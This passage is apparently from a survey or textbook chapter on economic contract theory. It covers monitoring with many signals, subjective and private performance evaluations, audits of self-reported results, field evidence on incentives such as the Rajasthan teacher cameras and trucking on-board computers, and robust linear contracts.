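A two-wage contract with a pass mark can also work well when the principal has plenty of free data. In *Monitoring with Rich Data*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) consider a risk-averse agent who chooses an action once, after which the principal sees n independent signals about it. With unlimited data, she would know his action and could achieve the first-best. They study how quickly different contracts approach the first-best as n grows.

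The answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Bonham and Riggs-Cragun used for the agent's cost. If a signal x has probability p(x) under the agent's deviation and q(x) under the intended action, the divergence is

KL(p, q) = Σₓ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is larger if the deviation is easier to detect. In the running example, it is ½ ln 3 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29 when the agent makes an ordinary effort instead of working hard.

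Let K be the smallest divergence for any action that costs the agent less than the intended one. Frick and colleagues prove that the extra cost of the best contract, compared with the first-best, is

e^(−Kn + o(n)),

where o(n) stands for a term that becomes negligible relative to n. The best contract with only two wages has an extra cost of the same form. It may still cost more than the best contract overall, but with enough data, the difference is worth less to the principal than having 1 percent more signals.

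The pass mark is a threshold on the likelihood ratio of all the signals together. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this test catches at least as many shirkers as any other test that fails diligent agents equally often. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* uses the same lemma for contracts restricted to two payments. One of its examples is a health insurer that judges a patient's exercise from weekly weighings.

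### Why the pass mark should be lenient

The test can fail a diligent agent or pass a shirker. If it sometimes passes shirkers, the principal can restore the incentive by widening the gap between the two wages, which costs little when nearly all diligent agents pass. If it sometimes fails diligent agents, they face a risk that she has to compensate them for. With plenty of data, the extra cost therefore shrinks at the same rate as the chance that a diligent agent fails. She should set the pass mark as low as she can, just above a shirker's average result.

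In their Gaussian example, each signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 1 if the agent works and 0 if he shirks. With a pass mark of m between 0 and 1, the chance that he fails despite working shrinks roughly like

e^(−n(1 − m)²/2).

A mark of 0.5, halfway between the averages, gives a rate of 1/8. A mark of 0.1 gives a rate of about 0.4. As the mark approaches 0, the rate approaches 1/2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

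Linear pay improves much more slowly as the number of signals, n, grows. Working raises the expected average signal by 1 whatever the value of n, so the slope of pay cannot approach zero without removing the incentive to work. The average signal has a variance of 1/n, so the variance of the agent's pay and the premium for bearing that risk are both proportional to 1/n. The premium falls faster with a pass mark because pay is the same for all the results that a diligent agent is likely to produce.

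The agent's utility from a wage w is 1 − e^(−0.1w), and working lowers his utility by 0.8, so the first-best wage is about 16.1. The table gives the extra cost of each contract.

| Number of signals | Pass mark of 0.1 | Pass mark of 0.5 | Linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7 | Impossible | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

With three signals, linear pay is slightly better than the lenient test, and the stricter test can't work because no bonus is large enough. With four or more signals, the lenient test is better than linear pay, and with enough signals the stricter test is too.

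Like Mirrlees's penalties, this contract rarely punishes an agent who works. But with enough signals, this contract usually punishes an agent who shirks, so the lower wage can be moderate.

The result also ranks monitoring methods for a principal with plenty of data. Suppose one method clears 99 percent of agents who work and catches 80 percent of those who shirk, while another clears 80 percent of agents who work and catches 99 percent of those who shirk. Neither is better for every agent when there is only one signal, but the first is better when there are many, because it rarely flags an agent who worked. Its divergence is 3.2, compared with 1.5 for the second, so one signal from the first method is worth about two from the second.

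### Limits of the result

A rate of convergence describes what happens when n, the number of signals, is large. It doesn't identify the best contract for a given amount of data, and how much data is enough depends on the agent's preferences and the noise. Extra signals may also add less information if the same luck affects them all. Frick and colleagues extend the result to correlated signals, but only if the data as a whole become precise enough to reveal the action.

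The agent must also be unable to adjust his effort often as the signals arrive. He may adjust it occasionally, but an agent who continually watches his results and responds to them, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model, could relax as soon as he was sure of passing.

A lenient mark also requires the principal to know what signals a shirker produces. If she sets the mark at 0.1 in the Gaussian example but a shirker's signals average 0.2, more data will make him more likely to pass.

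The rate also holds only if the principal can set the lower wage low enough to keep the agent's expected utility at his outside option. If a floor on pay prevents this, all contracts approach the first-best more slowly, but those with two wages still approach it as fast as any others.

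## Signals that only one side can see

Nearly all the contracts so far rely on signals that the principal, the agent and a court can all see, so the agent can prove he earned a bonus if the principal refuses to pay it. But a court could hardly settle a dispute about the quality of someone's teaching, even if both parties know how good it was. Economists call such a signal observable but unverifiable.

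Sometimes only one party sees the signal. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, gives the example of an analyst who writes a report for his boss. Both can count the pages, but only the boss knows how valuable she finds it. A private signal adds a second incentive problem to that of the agent's hidden effort, because whoever sees the signal can lie about it.

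### When the principal is the only judge

A principal who promises a bonus for good work can save money by saying the work was bad, so the agent won't work for the bonus. She has no reason to lie if she pays out the same total whatever she reports. But the agent still has to lose something after a bad report, so that money must go to a third party or disappear. Economists call this money burning. Fuchs mentions baseball teams that fine their players and give the money to charity.

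For example, suppose both sides are risk-neutral and effort costs the agent 1. If the agent makes the effort, the principal forms a good opinion of his work with probability 0.9. If he doesn't, the probability is 0.5. Effort reduces the chance of a bad report by 0.4, so the penalty for a bad report has to be 1/0.4 = 2.5. An agent who works still gets a bad report with probability 0.1, so the expected waste is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25.

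If the agent's outside option is worth nothing and the principal can charge him, she pays out 1.25 whatever she reports. After a good report, the agent receives all of it. After a bad one, the 1.25 goes to a charity, and the agent pays the charity another 1.25. He gets 1 on average, which just covers his effort. If the signal were verifiable, the principal would pay only 1 on average, so she loses 0.25 because her opinion is private, even though both sides are risk-neutral. Selling the agent the project wouldn't help if his income from it still depended on her report.

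In general, if the chance of a good report is p with effort and q without it, and effort costs c, the expected waste is

c(1 − p)/(p − q).

There is no waste if p is 1, because an agent who works then never gets a bad report.

Fuchs suggests two ways to avoid the waste by involving other people. One is to have a supervisor on a fixed wage judge the agent, since her pay would not depend on her verdict. But she costs money, and either side might bribe her. The other is to promise a prize to the better of two agents, with ties broken at random. The principal has to pay the prize to one of them, so she gains nothing by lying. In the example, effort raises an agent's chance of winning by 0.2, so a prize of 5 is enough. Comparing two agents is useful here even if their luck is unrelated, whereas earlier it was useful only if the same luck affected both. However, the agents may collude or sabotage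 each other.

*Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations* (Lang, 2023) shows that a lottery can replace the charity if the agent is more risk-averse than the principal. Suppose the principal is risk-neutral and a payment t gives the agent utility of 2√t. She pays him 4 after a good report, which gives him utility of 4. After a bad report, she gives him a 14 percent chance of receiving 28.4. This also costs her 4 on average but gives him utility of only 1.5, which creates the difference of 2.5 needed to make him work. In practice, the lottery could be a grant of stock options or arbitration with an uncertain outcome.

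The lottery also makes the contract harder to renegotiate. When money is about to go to a charity, the principal and the agent would both rather split it, and if they expect to do so, the penalty no longer works as a deterrent. Once the lottery has been drawn, one side can gain only if the other loses, so Lang recommends drawing it as soon as the parties have made their reports.

### Grades and self-assessments

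In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003), the agent is risk-averse and the principal can give more than two grades. The best contract compresses pay more than it would with a verifiable measure. If the agent has no useful opinion of his own work, he gets the same pay for every grade except the worst.

The principal's total outlay is fixed, so she no longer saves money by paying less for a mediocre grade. A pay cut only hurts the agent, and the principal has to make up for it with a higher wage. She should therefore penalize only the grade that is the strongest evidence of shirking. Under Holmström's formula, by contrast, pay would usually differ from one grade to the next.

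If the agent does have an opinion of his work, the contract can use it to keep the principal honest. Suppose in the example he shares her opinion 80 percent of the time. After a bad report, she can now keep the 2.5 he loses, but she pays a fine of 3.125 to a third party if he says his work was good. If she thought the work was good and reported that it was bad, she would save 2.5 and expect a fine of 0.8 × 3.125 = 2.5, so she would gain nothing.

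Money is wasted only when they honestly disagree about work she considers bad. The expected waste falls from 0.25 to 0.1 × 0.2 × 3.125 ≈ 0.06, and it would be zero if they always agreed. The agent's pay doesn't depend on what he says about himself, so he has no reason to lie either. In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation: The Effects of Timing, Malfeasance, and Guile*, MacLeod and Tan call an arrangement like this, where the principal reports first, an authority contract.

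MacLeod argued that the agent's pay should depend only on the principal's report, assuming that her opinion contains all the information about effort that the agent's does. In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, Chen, Chen and Ho (2016) found a gap in MacLeod's proof and a counterexample with three grades. Under his assumption the result does hold with two grades, but without it, the result can fail even then. If the agent's information is precise enough compared with the principal's, the roles can be reversed, so that what the principal pays out depends only on the agent's report, while the agent's pay depends on both reports.

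MacLeod also concluded that discrimination against a worker lowers his performance as well as his pay. A comparison of workers who perform equally well may therefore underestimate discrimination.

### Promises backed by the future

If both parties can see the results but a court can't, they may not have to waste any money, because a principal who breaks her promise to pay a bonus can lose the agent's effort in later periods. Economists call an agreement that relies on this threat a relational contract.

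The value of the relationship limits how large a bonus the principal can credibly promise. Suppose the relationship brings her 1 more per period than she could get without it, and she values each period δ times as much as the one before. Future periods of the relationship are then worth δ/(1 − δ) to her. She will pay a bonus of 2.5 only if they are worth at least that much, so δ must be at least about 0.71.

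Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that the best contract can be the same in every period. As Chen and colleagues explain, pay in his moral hazard model takes only two levels, high and low. The value of continuing the relationship limits the gap between them. Since the agent is risk-neutral, the principal gets the most incentive from that gap by paying the high wage for every result that effort makes more likely and the low wage for the rest.

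Good verifiable measures can undermine such promises. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy found in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994) that a firm with nearly perfect objective measures can't make credible promises based on subjective ones, because it could break them and still do well. In the example, if δ is 0.8, the future is worth 4, enough to support the bonus. But if an objective measure would let the principal earn 0.6 per period after breaking her promise, she would lose only 0.4 per period, worth 1.6 in total, so the agent would not believe her.

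### Withholding feedback

Repetition also helps when only the principal sees the results, but for a different reason. Fuchs shows that she should wait until the end of the contract to give the agent her evaluation.

Suppose the agent in the original example works for two periods and nobody discounts the future. If the principal reports after each period, the expected waste is 0.25 per period, or 0.5 in total. If she reports only at the end and penalizes him only when both results were bad, the penalty has to be 25. He has a 1 percent chance of incurring it if he works in both periods and a 5 percent chance if he shirks in one. Shirking once would save him 1 in effort but raise his expected penalty by 1, so he works. The expected waste is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, half as much as with separate reports.

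The saving comes from using the same threat to deter shirking in both periods. Making the penalty rarer saves nothing by itself, because the penalty's size rises in proportion. With more periods, the expected waste remains 0.25, but each extra period multiplies the penalty by ten.

Feedback would undermine the scheme, because an agent who learned that his first result was good would know he was safe from the penalty and would stop working. He may also be able to guess this without feedback. Chan and Zheng (2009) find that over several periods, the waste increases with the correlation between the two parties' evaluations. They also find that an agent who improves should earn more than one who gets worse, even if both have the same number of good evaluations.

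In a relationship without a fixed end, the principal can destroy value by firing the agent, so the contract doesn't need to make her give money to charity. Fuchs considers an agent who receives a fixed wage equal to his expected output. This wage makes the principal indifferent between keeping him and firing him, so she has no reason to lie about his results. At regular reviews, she may fire him if all his results since the last review were bad.

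Suppose his work creates a surplus of 1 per period when he makes the effort, and δ is 0.97. With a review every period, she has to fire him about 10 percent of the time after a bad result, and they lose 25 percent of the first-best surplus. With a review every two periods, she has to fire him 91 percent of the time after two bad results, but they lose only 13 percent. A three-period review would require a punishment worse than firing him. As δ approaches 1, longer reviews become possible and the loss approaches zero.

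Fuchs also proves that any contract in this setting has the same payoffs as one that pays the agent a constant wage and gives him no feedback until he is fired. MacLeod had concluded that the best contract uses bonuses rather than the threat of dismissal, but his model has only one period.

### When more private information reduces effort

Better information can make a principal worse off if only they see it. Zhu (2018), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, explains this by distinguishing a bad signal's incentive power, which depends on how far effort lowers its probability, from its statistical power, which depends on the ratio of its probability without effort to its probability with effort.

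In the original example, effort lowers the probability of a bad report from 0.5 to 0.1. The difference between these probabilities, 0.4, determines the penalty, 1/0.4 = 2.5. Their ratio, 5, determines the expected waste, 1/(5 − 1) = 0.25.

Now suppose the principal learns of customer complaints, and later also starts to notice whether the agent looks busy. The two signals are independent.

| Bad signal | Chance with effort | Chance without effort | Penalty needed | Expected waste |
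|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint | 0.4% | 2% | 62.5 | 0.25 |
| The agent looks idle | 45% | 50% | 20 | 9 |
| Either of these | 45.2% | 51% | 17.3 | 7.8 |

Looking idle is weak evidence of shirking, but effort reduces the probability of looking idle more than the probability of a complaint. The principal would like to promise to ignore this signal, but in Zhu's model her report doesn't affect what she pays, so she cares only about how hard the agent works. For a given penalty, he works hardest if any bad sign leads to a bad report. She therefore gives him a bad report whenever he looks idle, which happens nearly half the time even if he works.

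Both sides foresee this when they sign. If effort adds less than 7.8 to the surplus, they are better off with no penalty and no effort, even though effort was worthwhile when the principal saw only complaints. In Zhu's own example, the principal checks at very short intervals and sees only rare bad events. If she also sees a Brownian motion whose drift depends on effort, the best contract becomes a flat wage with zero effort.

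Extra public signals never hurt a principal who can commit to a contract, because the contract can give weak signals little or no weight. When the signals are private, nobody can check which one led to a bad report.

Zhu's result depends on what the principal does when she is indifferent between reports. She could ignore signs that the agent is idle, and in the models of Levin, MacLeod and Fuchs, which allow this, better monitoring never hurts. Zhu considers such a rule implausible because it amounts to a commitment the principal can't make. The companion paper, *A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts* (2018), rules it out and finds that the best contract combines a wage above the agent's outside option with pass-or-fail reports and the threat of dismissal.

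The same assumption reverses Fuchs's conclusion about delay. By the time of a two-period review, the principal can no longer affect the agent's first-period effort. If she wants as much effort as possible in the second period, she would judge him on that period alone, so he would not work in the first. Zhu finds that it can help if the principal checks a running total less often, because she then never sees the small ups and downs that would tempt her to fail the agent. A longer interval between checks gives her stronger evidence but makes the threat of dismissal more distant.

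### When only the agent knows the result

A chief executive reports the company's earnings to the board, and a regulated firm reports its costs. If the principal has no other information, the agent will report whichever result pays best. He will be honest only if every result pays the same, but then he has no reason to work. Roger (2011), in *Moral hazard with discrete soft information*, shows that the principal therefore needs some form of audit to get any effort.

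In Townsend's model, the investor can verify a report exactly, at a cost. In Roger's model, audits sometimes miss a lie, though they are more likely to catch a large one. An agent who is caught gets nothing.

Suppose the risk-neutral agent in the running example can't hide a 0 but can report a 1 as a 7, and an audit catches this lie with probability d. The principal has to pay 3 more for a 7 than for a 1 to make him work hard, and at least 1 − d times as much for a 1 as for a 7 to keep him honest. The lowest payments that do both are 3/d for a 7 and 3/d − 3 for a 1.

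| Chance of catching a lie | Payment for a 7 | Payment for a 1 | Expected pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 2.83 | 3.17 |
| 6/7 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

If the chance of catching a lie is below 6/7, she does better to settle for ordinary effort and keep 3. That contract pays the same for a 1 as for a 7, so the agent gains nothing by lying.

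She could also tolerate the lie by paying 3/d for a reported 7 and nothing for a reported 1. An agent with a 1 would then report a 7 and go undetected often enough to earn 3/d − 3 on average, so her expected costs would be the same.

In *Optimal contract under moral hazard with soft information*, Roger (2012) finds that when the agent is risk-averse and there is a continuous range of results, the best contract never makes him honest about every result. If he tells the truth about some results, he exaggerates the worse ones, because he then has little pay to lose if an audit exposes him. The agent's pay resembles a stock option, partly because the penalty for lying is limited.

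When a principal inspects the agent's actions, she can often inspect less if she pays more. But in Roger's model, she combines stronger incentives with better audits, because stronger incentives make lying more profitable.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that a principal can get both effort and honesty if she can pay a separate reward for telling the truth. Roger objects that the reward might have to be very large and that executives' contracts don't usually include a bonus for not misleading shareholders. *Dynamic contracting under soft information* (Roger, 2019) studies a repeated version of the model and finds that audits and penalties can keep the agent honest as long as his future in the job is worth enough to him. If that value falls below a threshold, the principal dismisses him.

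## What workplace evidence shows

Economists have checked several of the theory's predictions against real contracts. The theory predicts that agents whose results are noisier will have weaker incentives, and that better measurement will change how people work and which contracts they get. It also predicts that a bonus for an easily measured task will draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure, and that pay will not depend on luck that the principal can identify.

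Field experiments support the prediction about better measurement. There is also good evidence that bonuses can harm unmeasured work, though they don't always. The evidence on noise is mixed, and economists still disagree about luck.

### Do noisier results mean weaker incentives?

In the linear model, the agent's share of output falls as the variance of the measure rises. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* surveys the tests of this prediction published or circulating by 2002. The table shows how many studies found a statistically significant relationship in either direction.

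| Setting | Weaker incentives where risk is higher | Stronger incentives where risk is higher | No significant relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchising | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Most of the executive studies compared the volatility of a firm's returns with the strength of its executives' incentives. The sharecropping studies compared the tenant's share of the crop with the variability of yields or profits. The franchising studies examined whether a chain employed a manager to run an outlet or sold the right to run it to an independent owner, whose income comes from its profits.

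None of these studies was an experiment, and the results can depend on the statistical method. One of the executive studies found the predicted negative relationship in a simple regression, but not after it allowed for the possibility that pay and risk influence each other.

Prendergast's explanation is that principals give agents more freedom when they are unsure what needs doing, and then have to pay for output so that agents use that freedom well. Suppose an agent can work on either of two projects and knows what each would bring in, while the principal knows only that both values come from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If she pays him for effort alone, he works on whichever project he enjoys more, and she gets an average one. If she pays for output, he picks the better project, which brings in about 0.56σ more on average. If measuring output costs her 1 more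 than checking effort, paying for output is worthwhile only if σ exceeds about 1.8.

The agent in this model is risk-neutral, so noise doesn't make incentives more expensive. If he disliked risk, both effects would be present, and either could be stronger.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Eight studies in the survey measured the cost of supervising an outlet directly, for example by its distance from headquarters. All eight found that chains franchise more when supervision is costly. Francine Lafontaine found in 1992 that chains were more likely to franchise in riskier businesses. But among chains that did franchise, she found no significant relationship between risk and the royalty rate, which determines how much of the revenue the franchisee keeps.

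C.H. Hanumantha Rao had suggested a similar explanation in 1971 for farms in Andhra Pradesh, India. Tobacco yields were much less certain than rice yields, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and so bear all the risk. Rao pointed out that tobacco farmers had more decisions to make. Land suited to rice was seldom good for anything else, so rice farmers hardly changed the area they planted when prices changed.

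If Prendergast is right, the trade-off should be easier to see among workers with the same amount of authority. DeVaro and Kurtulus tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority* (2010), using a 1998 survey of British workplaces. They found that riskier work came with more authority, and that authority came with more incentive pay. The evidence for a trade-off between risk and incentives became stronger once they took authority into account. But a survey can't rule out that other differences between the workplaces explain these results.

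The explanation applies only where output can be measured well, and output may be easier to manipulate in uncertain work. A surgeon whose pay depended on mortality rates might turn away risky patients. Colleagues would probably notice if the surgeon avoided a difficult appendectomy, but they might not notice in experimental surgery, where there are fewer standards to judge by. The explanation also predicts little about chief executives if their boards rarely restrict them, because they have a free hand whether or not business is uncertain.

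### Who takes the risky jobs

The formula for the best share also depends on the agent's risk aversion, which researchers can rarely observe. If less risk-averse people choose riskier work, a comparison across jobs can give the wrong answer. Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini raised this problem in a 2002 study of sharecropping.

The table shows how this can happen by giving the best share, 1/(1 + rcs²), for two farmers and two crops when the cost parameter c is 1.

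| | Safe crop (variance 0.5) | Risky crop (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious farmer (r = 2) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Bold farmer (r = 0.5) | 4/5 | 2/3 |

Either farmer should get a smaller share of the risky crop than of the safe one. But if the cautious farmer grows the safe crop for a 1/2 share and the bold one grows the risky crop for a 2/3 share, an economist who sees only their contracts will wrongly conclude that incentives get stronger as risk increases.

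People may also choose their contracts for reasons other than their attitude to risk. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) offered online data-entry workers a choice between a piece rate and a randomly set fixed wage. He found evidence that people work less hard when their pay is guaranteed, and that less productive people are more likely to accept the guarantee. Comparing the output of workers who chose each contract would therefore exaggerate how much a piece rate raises a given worker's output.

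In a laboratory, researchers can set the noise themselves. Corgnet and Hernán-González (2019) found that when the link between effort and output was noisier, people acting as principals raised fixed pay and reduced performance pay, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, the agents produced substantially more in the noisy setting, despite their weaker incentives.

The prediction also depends on how people evaluate risk. In *Against the Odds!*, Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) show that it still holds in a theory where people give too much or too little weight to some probabilities. It can fail if people care about skewness as well as variance, for instance because they like a small chance of a very large gain.

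In field data, riskier jobs do not generally have weaker incentives. This doesn't mean that risk has no effect on contracts, because the data can't show what would happen if a given job became riskier while the worker and his responsibilities stayed the same.

### Cameras in village schools

The best evidence on measurement comes from a randomized experiment in Rajasthan, India, described in *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011). The charity Seva Mandir ran single-teacher village schools, and the teachers were often absent. In 2003, it gave cameras to teachers in 57 schools. A student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera recorded the time. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

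Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' attendance and 50 rupees for each day after that. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees, the amount a teacher with a camera earned for 20 days' attendance. Seva Mandir could in principle dismiss teachers in the comparison schools for poor attendance, but dismissed nobody during the study.

The researchers made unannounced visits to all the schools for 30 months. Teachers were absent 21 percent of the time in the schools with cameras and 42 percent in the others. Children in the camera schools received about 30 percent more teaching. After a year, their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher, a gain similar to those from other successful education programs.

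The main weakness is that the cameras and the new pay scheme arrived together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues separated the two with a statistical model. Near the end of a month, a teacher who has seldom come to work can no longer reach the tenth day, so turning up earns nothing extra. On the first of the next month the count starts again, so the incentive changes overnight although the camera is still there. The researchers used such changes to estimate how teachers responded to money. When they set the bonus to zero in their preferred models, predicted attendance was close to that in the comparison schools. This suggests that the cameras would have had little effect on attendance without the bonus.

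The same model implies that Seva Mandir could have achieved the same average attendance for 22 percent less by raising the bonus cutoff to 21 days and the bonus to 75 rupees a day.

A later program for government nurses in Rajasthan supports the same conclusion. The nurses had to stamp the time and date when they were at work, and the government announced that it would halve the pay of nurses who were absent half the time. Absence fell by about half in the first few months. Then the government began to excuse many absences, and although it kept collecting the stamps, the nurses were soon absent as often as those outside the program.

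### Trucks and telephone calls

Better measurement can also change who owns the equipment. A driver who owns his truck pays for the fuel and repairs, so he has a reason to drive carefully. In the model's terms, the principal has sold him the project. A trucking company's employee has less reason to take care unless the company can see how he drives, which an on-board computer makes possible.

In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard studied American trucking as on-board computers spread. Drivers were more likely to own their trucks for long hauls than for short ones. As companies adopted the computers, driver ownership fell, especially for longer hauls. Trucks with computers also had better fuel economy, and the difference was greater for company drivers than for owners, as one would expect if owners already drove carefully.

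Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* finds that the effect of on-board computers on contracts between 1987 and 1997 depended on what the computers could do. Features that improved drivers' incentives led companies to ship more of their goods in their own trucks, while features that helped dispatchers put trucks to better use led them to hire outside carriers more.

Companies chose whether to install the computers, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment. A firm that was already planning to employ its drivers might have bought computers for that reason. The pattern across different features and distances makes this less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

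Daniel Nagin and three co-authors studied the effect of monitoring alone in a 2002 paper on telephone fundraisers. The callers earned more if they reported more pledges, so they could gain by inventing some. Their employer called some of the supposed donors to check, and the researchers varied how often it appeared to do so. Many callers cheated more when checks seemed less common, as the inspection models predict. A substantial proportion did not, and they tended to think better of how the employer treated them.

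Some callers may not have noticed that the checks had changed. Even so, the result suggests that the usual formula for how often to inspect fits only some workers. If the principal can't tell in advance who will cheat, she may still have to inspect everyone at the same rate.

### Quantity and quality

To test whether a bonus for one task harms another, researchers need to measure something the employer does not. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2018) did this in Chinese factories where managers recorded only how much each worker produced. The researchers introduced a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. The data included more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers.

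The results depended on how the workers were paid before the bonus. Hong and colleagues found that among those on a flat wage, quantity rose greatly and quality fell sharply. Among those already on a piece rate, quantity rose only a little and the bonus had no significant effect on quality.

This fits the multitasking theory, since a worker on a piece rate already has a reason to put quantity first and a further bonus changes little. Piece rates may still have harmed quality before the experiment began. The sample is also fairly small, so a modest loss of quality among the piece-rate workers could have gone undetected.

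Other studies have found that quality does not fall under piece rates. A well-known example is Edward Lazear's 2000 study of Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields. The company could trace a faulty windshield to the worker who had fitted it, and he had to replace it in his own time, so the pay scheme rewarded quality as well as speed.

People can also keep doing unrewarded work if it takes little extra effort. The teachers with cameras earned money for attending, whether or not they taught. But on the random visits, those who were present were as likely to be teaching as those in the comparison schools. Duflo and colleagues suggest that coming to school was the hard part, and that teaching took little more effort once the teacher was there. Pay based on test scores has had more varied results. Some programs have led to manipulation or cheating, while others, including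 programs in Israel and India, have worked very well.

Workers who are rewarded for outperforming their colleagues can also gain by making those colleagues look worse, which their employer doesn't measure. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, Jeffrey Flory, Andreas Leibbrandt and John List ran a field experiment with more than 80 call centre workers, who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Pay based on relative performance raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also led to considerable cheating and sabotage. An employer who looked only at recorded output would overestimate the benefit.

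### Are chief executives paid for luck?

Sabotage is less of a concern when the benchmark is an oil price or the performance of a whole industry, which few executives can influence. The informativeness principle implies that shareholders should use such benchmarks to remove luck from executives' pay.

In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan estimated how much of a firm's performance came from events outside the chief executive's control, such as changes in oil prices and exchange rates, and then measured how pay responded to that part. If pay normally rises by $1 for every $1,000 of profit, and a higher oil price adds $10 million to profits, pay would rise by $10,000 at a firm that did not filter out luck at all. It would not change at a firm that filtered out luck completely.

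Bertrand and Mullainathan found no sign that firms filtered luck out of chief executives' pay, which responded as much to a dollar of profit from luck as to any other dollar. Better-governed firms rewarded luck less. They interpreted this to mean that many chief executives had gained control over their own pay and used good times as an excuse to raise it.

Later researchers added that executives gained more from good luck than they lost from bad luck, which seemed to support the view that executives set their own pay. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tried more than 200 specifications and found no such asymmetry. Their result removes one argument for that view, but it doesn't show that firms filter out luck, because pay can still rise with good luck and fall equally with bad luck.

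Pay for luck, which was present from the late 1990s, also became less common in the decade to 2016. The decline coincided with rules that made firms report the cost of stock options and disclose more about performance pay. These rules may have made it easier for shareholders to object to such pay, although the timing alone isn't proof that they did.

Shareholders might also have reasons to pay for luck. A boom may improve an executive's outside options, so the firm has to pay more to keep him. An oil company may also want its chief executive to drill more when the oil price rises, and he has less reason to do so if his pay excludes everything the price brings in. Even the standard theory doesn't always recommend filtering out luck. In Chaigneau and colleagues' example of the blockbuster drug, the best contract ignores market conditions. Firms have clearly paid for luck, but that may not have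 been a mistake.

### When the researcher's measure is noisy too

Researchers, like the principal, often rely on measures that contain errors. In the camera schools, Duflo and colleagues measured teachers' attendance from both occasional visits and daily photographs. They estimated how much higher test scores would be with a teacher who was always present than with one who was never there. In the first round of tests, the estimate was 0.39 standard deviations using the visits and 0.87 using the photographs.

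A few visits measure a teacher's attendance only roughly, and such random errors make a real relationship look weaker. By the second round of tests there had been more visits, and the two methods gave similar estimates, 1.17 and 0.98.

Studies of risk and incentives are hard to interpret when they use the volatility of a firm's returns to measure the noise in its executives' performance measures. Volatility is at best a rough guide to that noise, and it also reflects how much there is for a good executive to decide. In Prendergast's theory, having more to decide calls for stronger incentives. More data would reduce the random errors but would not separate noise from the need for good decisions.

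## Contracts that hold up when the principal knows little

So far, the principal has mostly known everything the agent could do and how likely each signal was after each action, and the best contracts depend on those details. In the running example, she pays only for a 7 because she knows that hard work raises the probability of a 7 by a factor of 5/3. A principal who hires an expert or enters a new market may know much less.

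Holmström and Milgrom derived linear pay from a model of effort repeated over time, but they suspected that linear contracts are popular because they are robust. They doubted that a "traditional Bayesian model", in which the principal assigns a probability to everything she is unsure of, was a good way to make this point. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, makes it with a model in which the principal assigns no probabilities to what the agent might be able to do.

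### Unknown actions

The principal in Carroll's model knows the costs of some of the agent's actions and the probabilities of the results each produces, but she does not know what other actions he can take. Both parties are risk-neutral, payments cannot be negative, and no action has a negative cost. She judges a contract by its guarantee, the lowest average profit she could make with it, whatever other actions the agent has. Economists call the contract with the highest guarantee robust, or max-min.

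Suppose the agent receives a share α of output, and one of the known actions costs him c and produces R on average.

1. The agent can always take the known action, so his payoff is at least αR − c, however many other actions he has.
2. Since no action has a negative cost, his average pay must also be at least αR − c.
3. For every unit she pays him, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α. Her average profit is therefore at least

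((1 − α)/α) · (αR − c).

If the agent's share is one third, for example, the principal keeps twice what she pays. If a known action would leave the agent with 400, she is guaranteed at least 800.

The principal cannot count on more than this bound, because the agent might have an action that takes no effort and produces just over (αR − c)/α on average. He would prefer that action to the known one, and her profit would be barely above the bound.

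Multiplied out, the guarantee is R + c − αR − c/α. It is highest at α = √(c/R), where it equals

(√R − √c)².

If the principal knows several actions the agent could take, she calculates the best share and its guarantee for each, then offers the share with the highest guarantee. In the running example, ordinary effort gives a share of 1/2 and a guarantee of (2 − 1)² = 1. Hard work gives a share of √(2/6) ≈ 0.58 and a guarantee of (√6 − √2)² ≈ 1.07, so she should offer about 58 percent.

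| Contract | Agent's best payoff from the known actions | Principal's guarantee | Her profit if there are no other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for a 7, otherwise nothing | 0.50 | 0.67 | 3.50 |
| Share of 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Share of 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Share of 0.58 | 1.46 | 1.07 | 2.54 |
| Share of 3/4 | 2.50 | 0.83 | 1.50 |

A share of 1/4 guarantees the principal nothing because the agent gains nothing from ordinary effort. He would switch to any costless action that produced even a little output.

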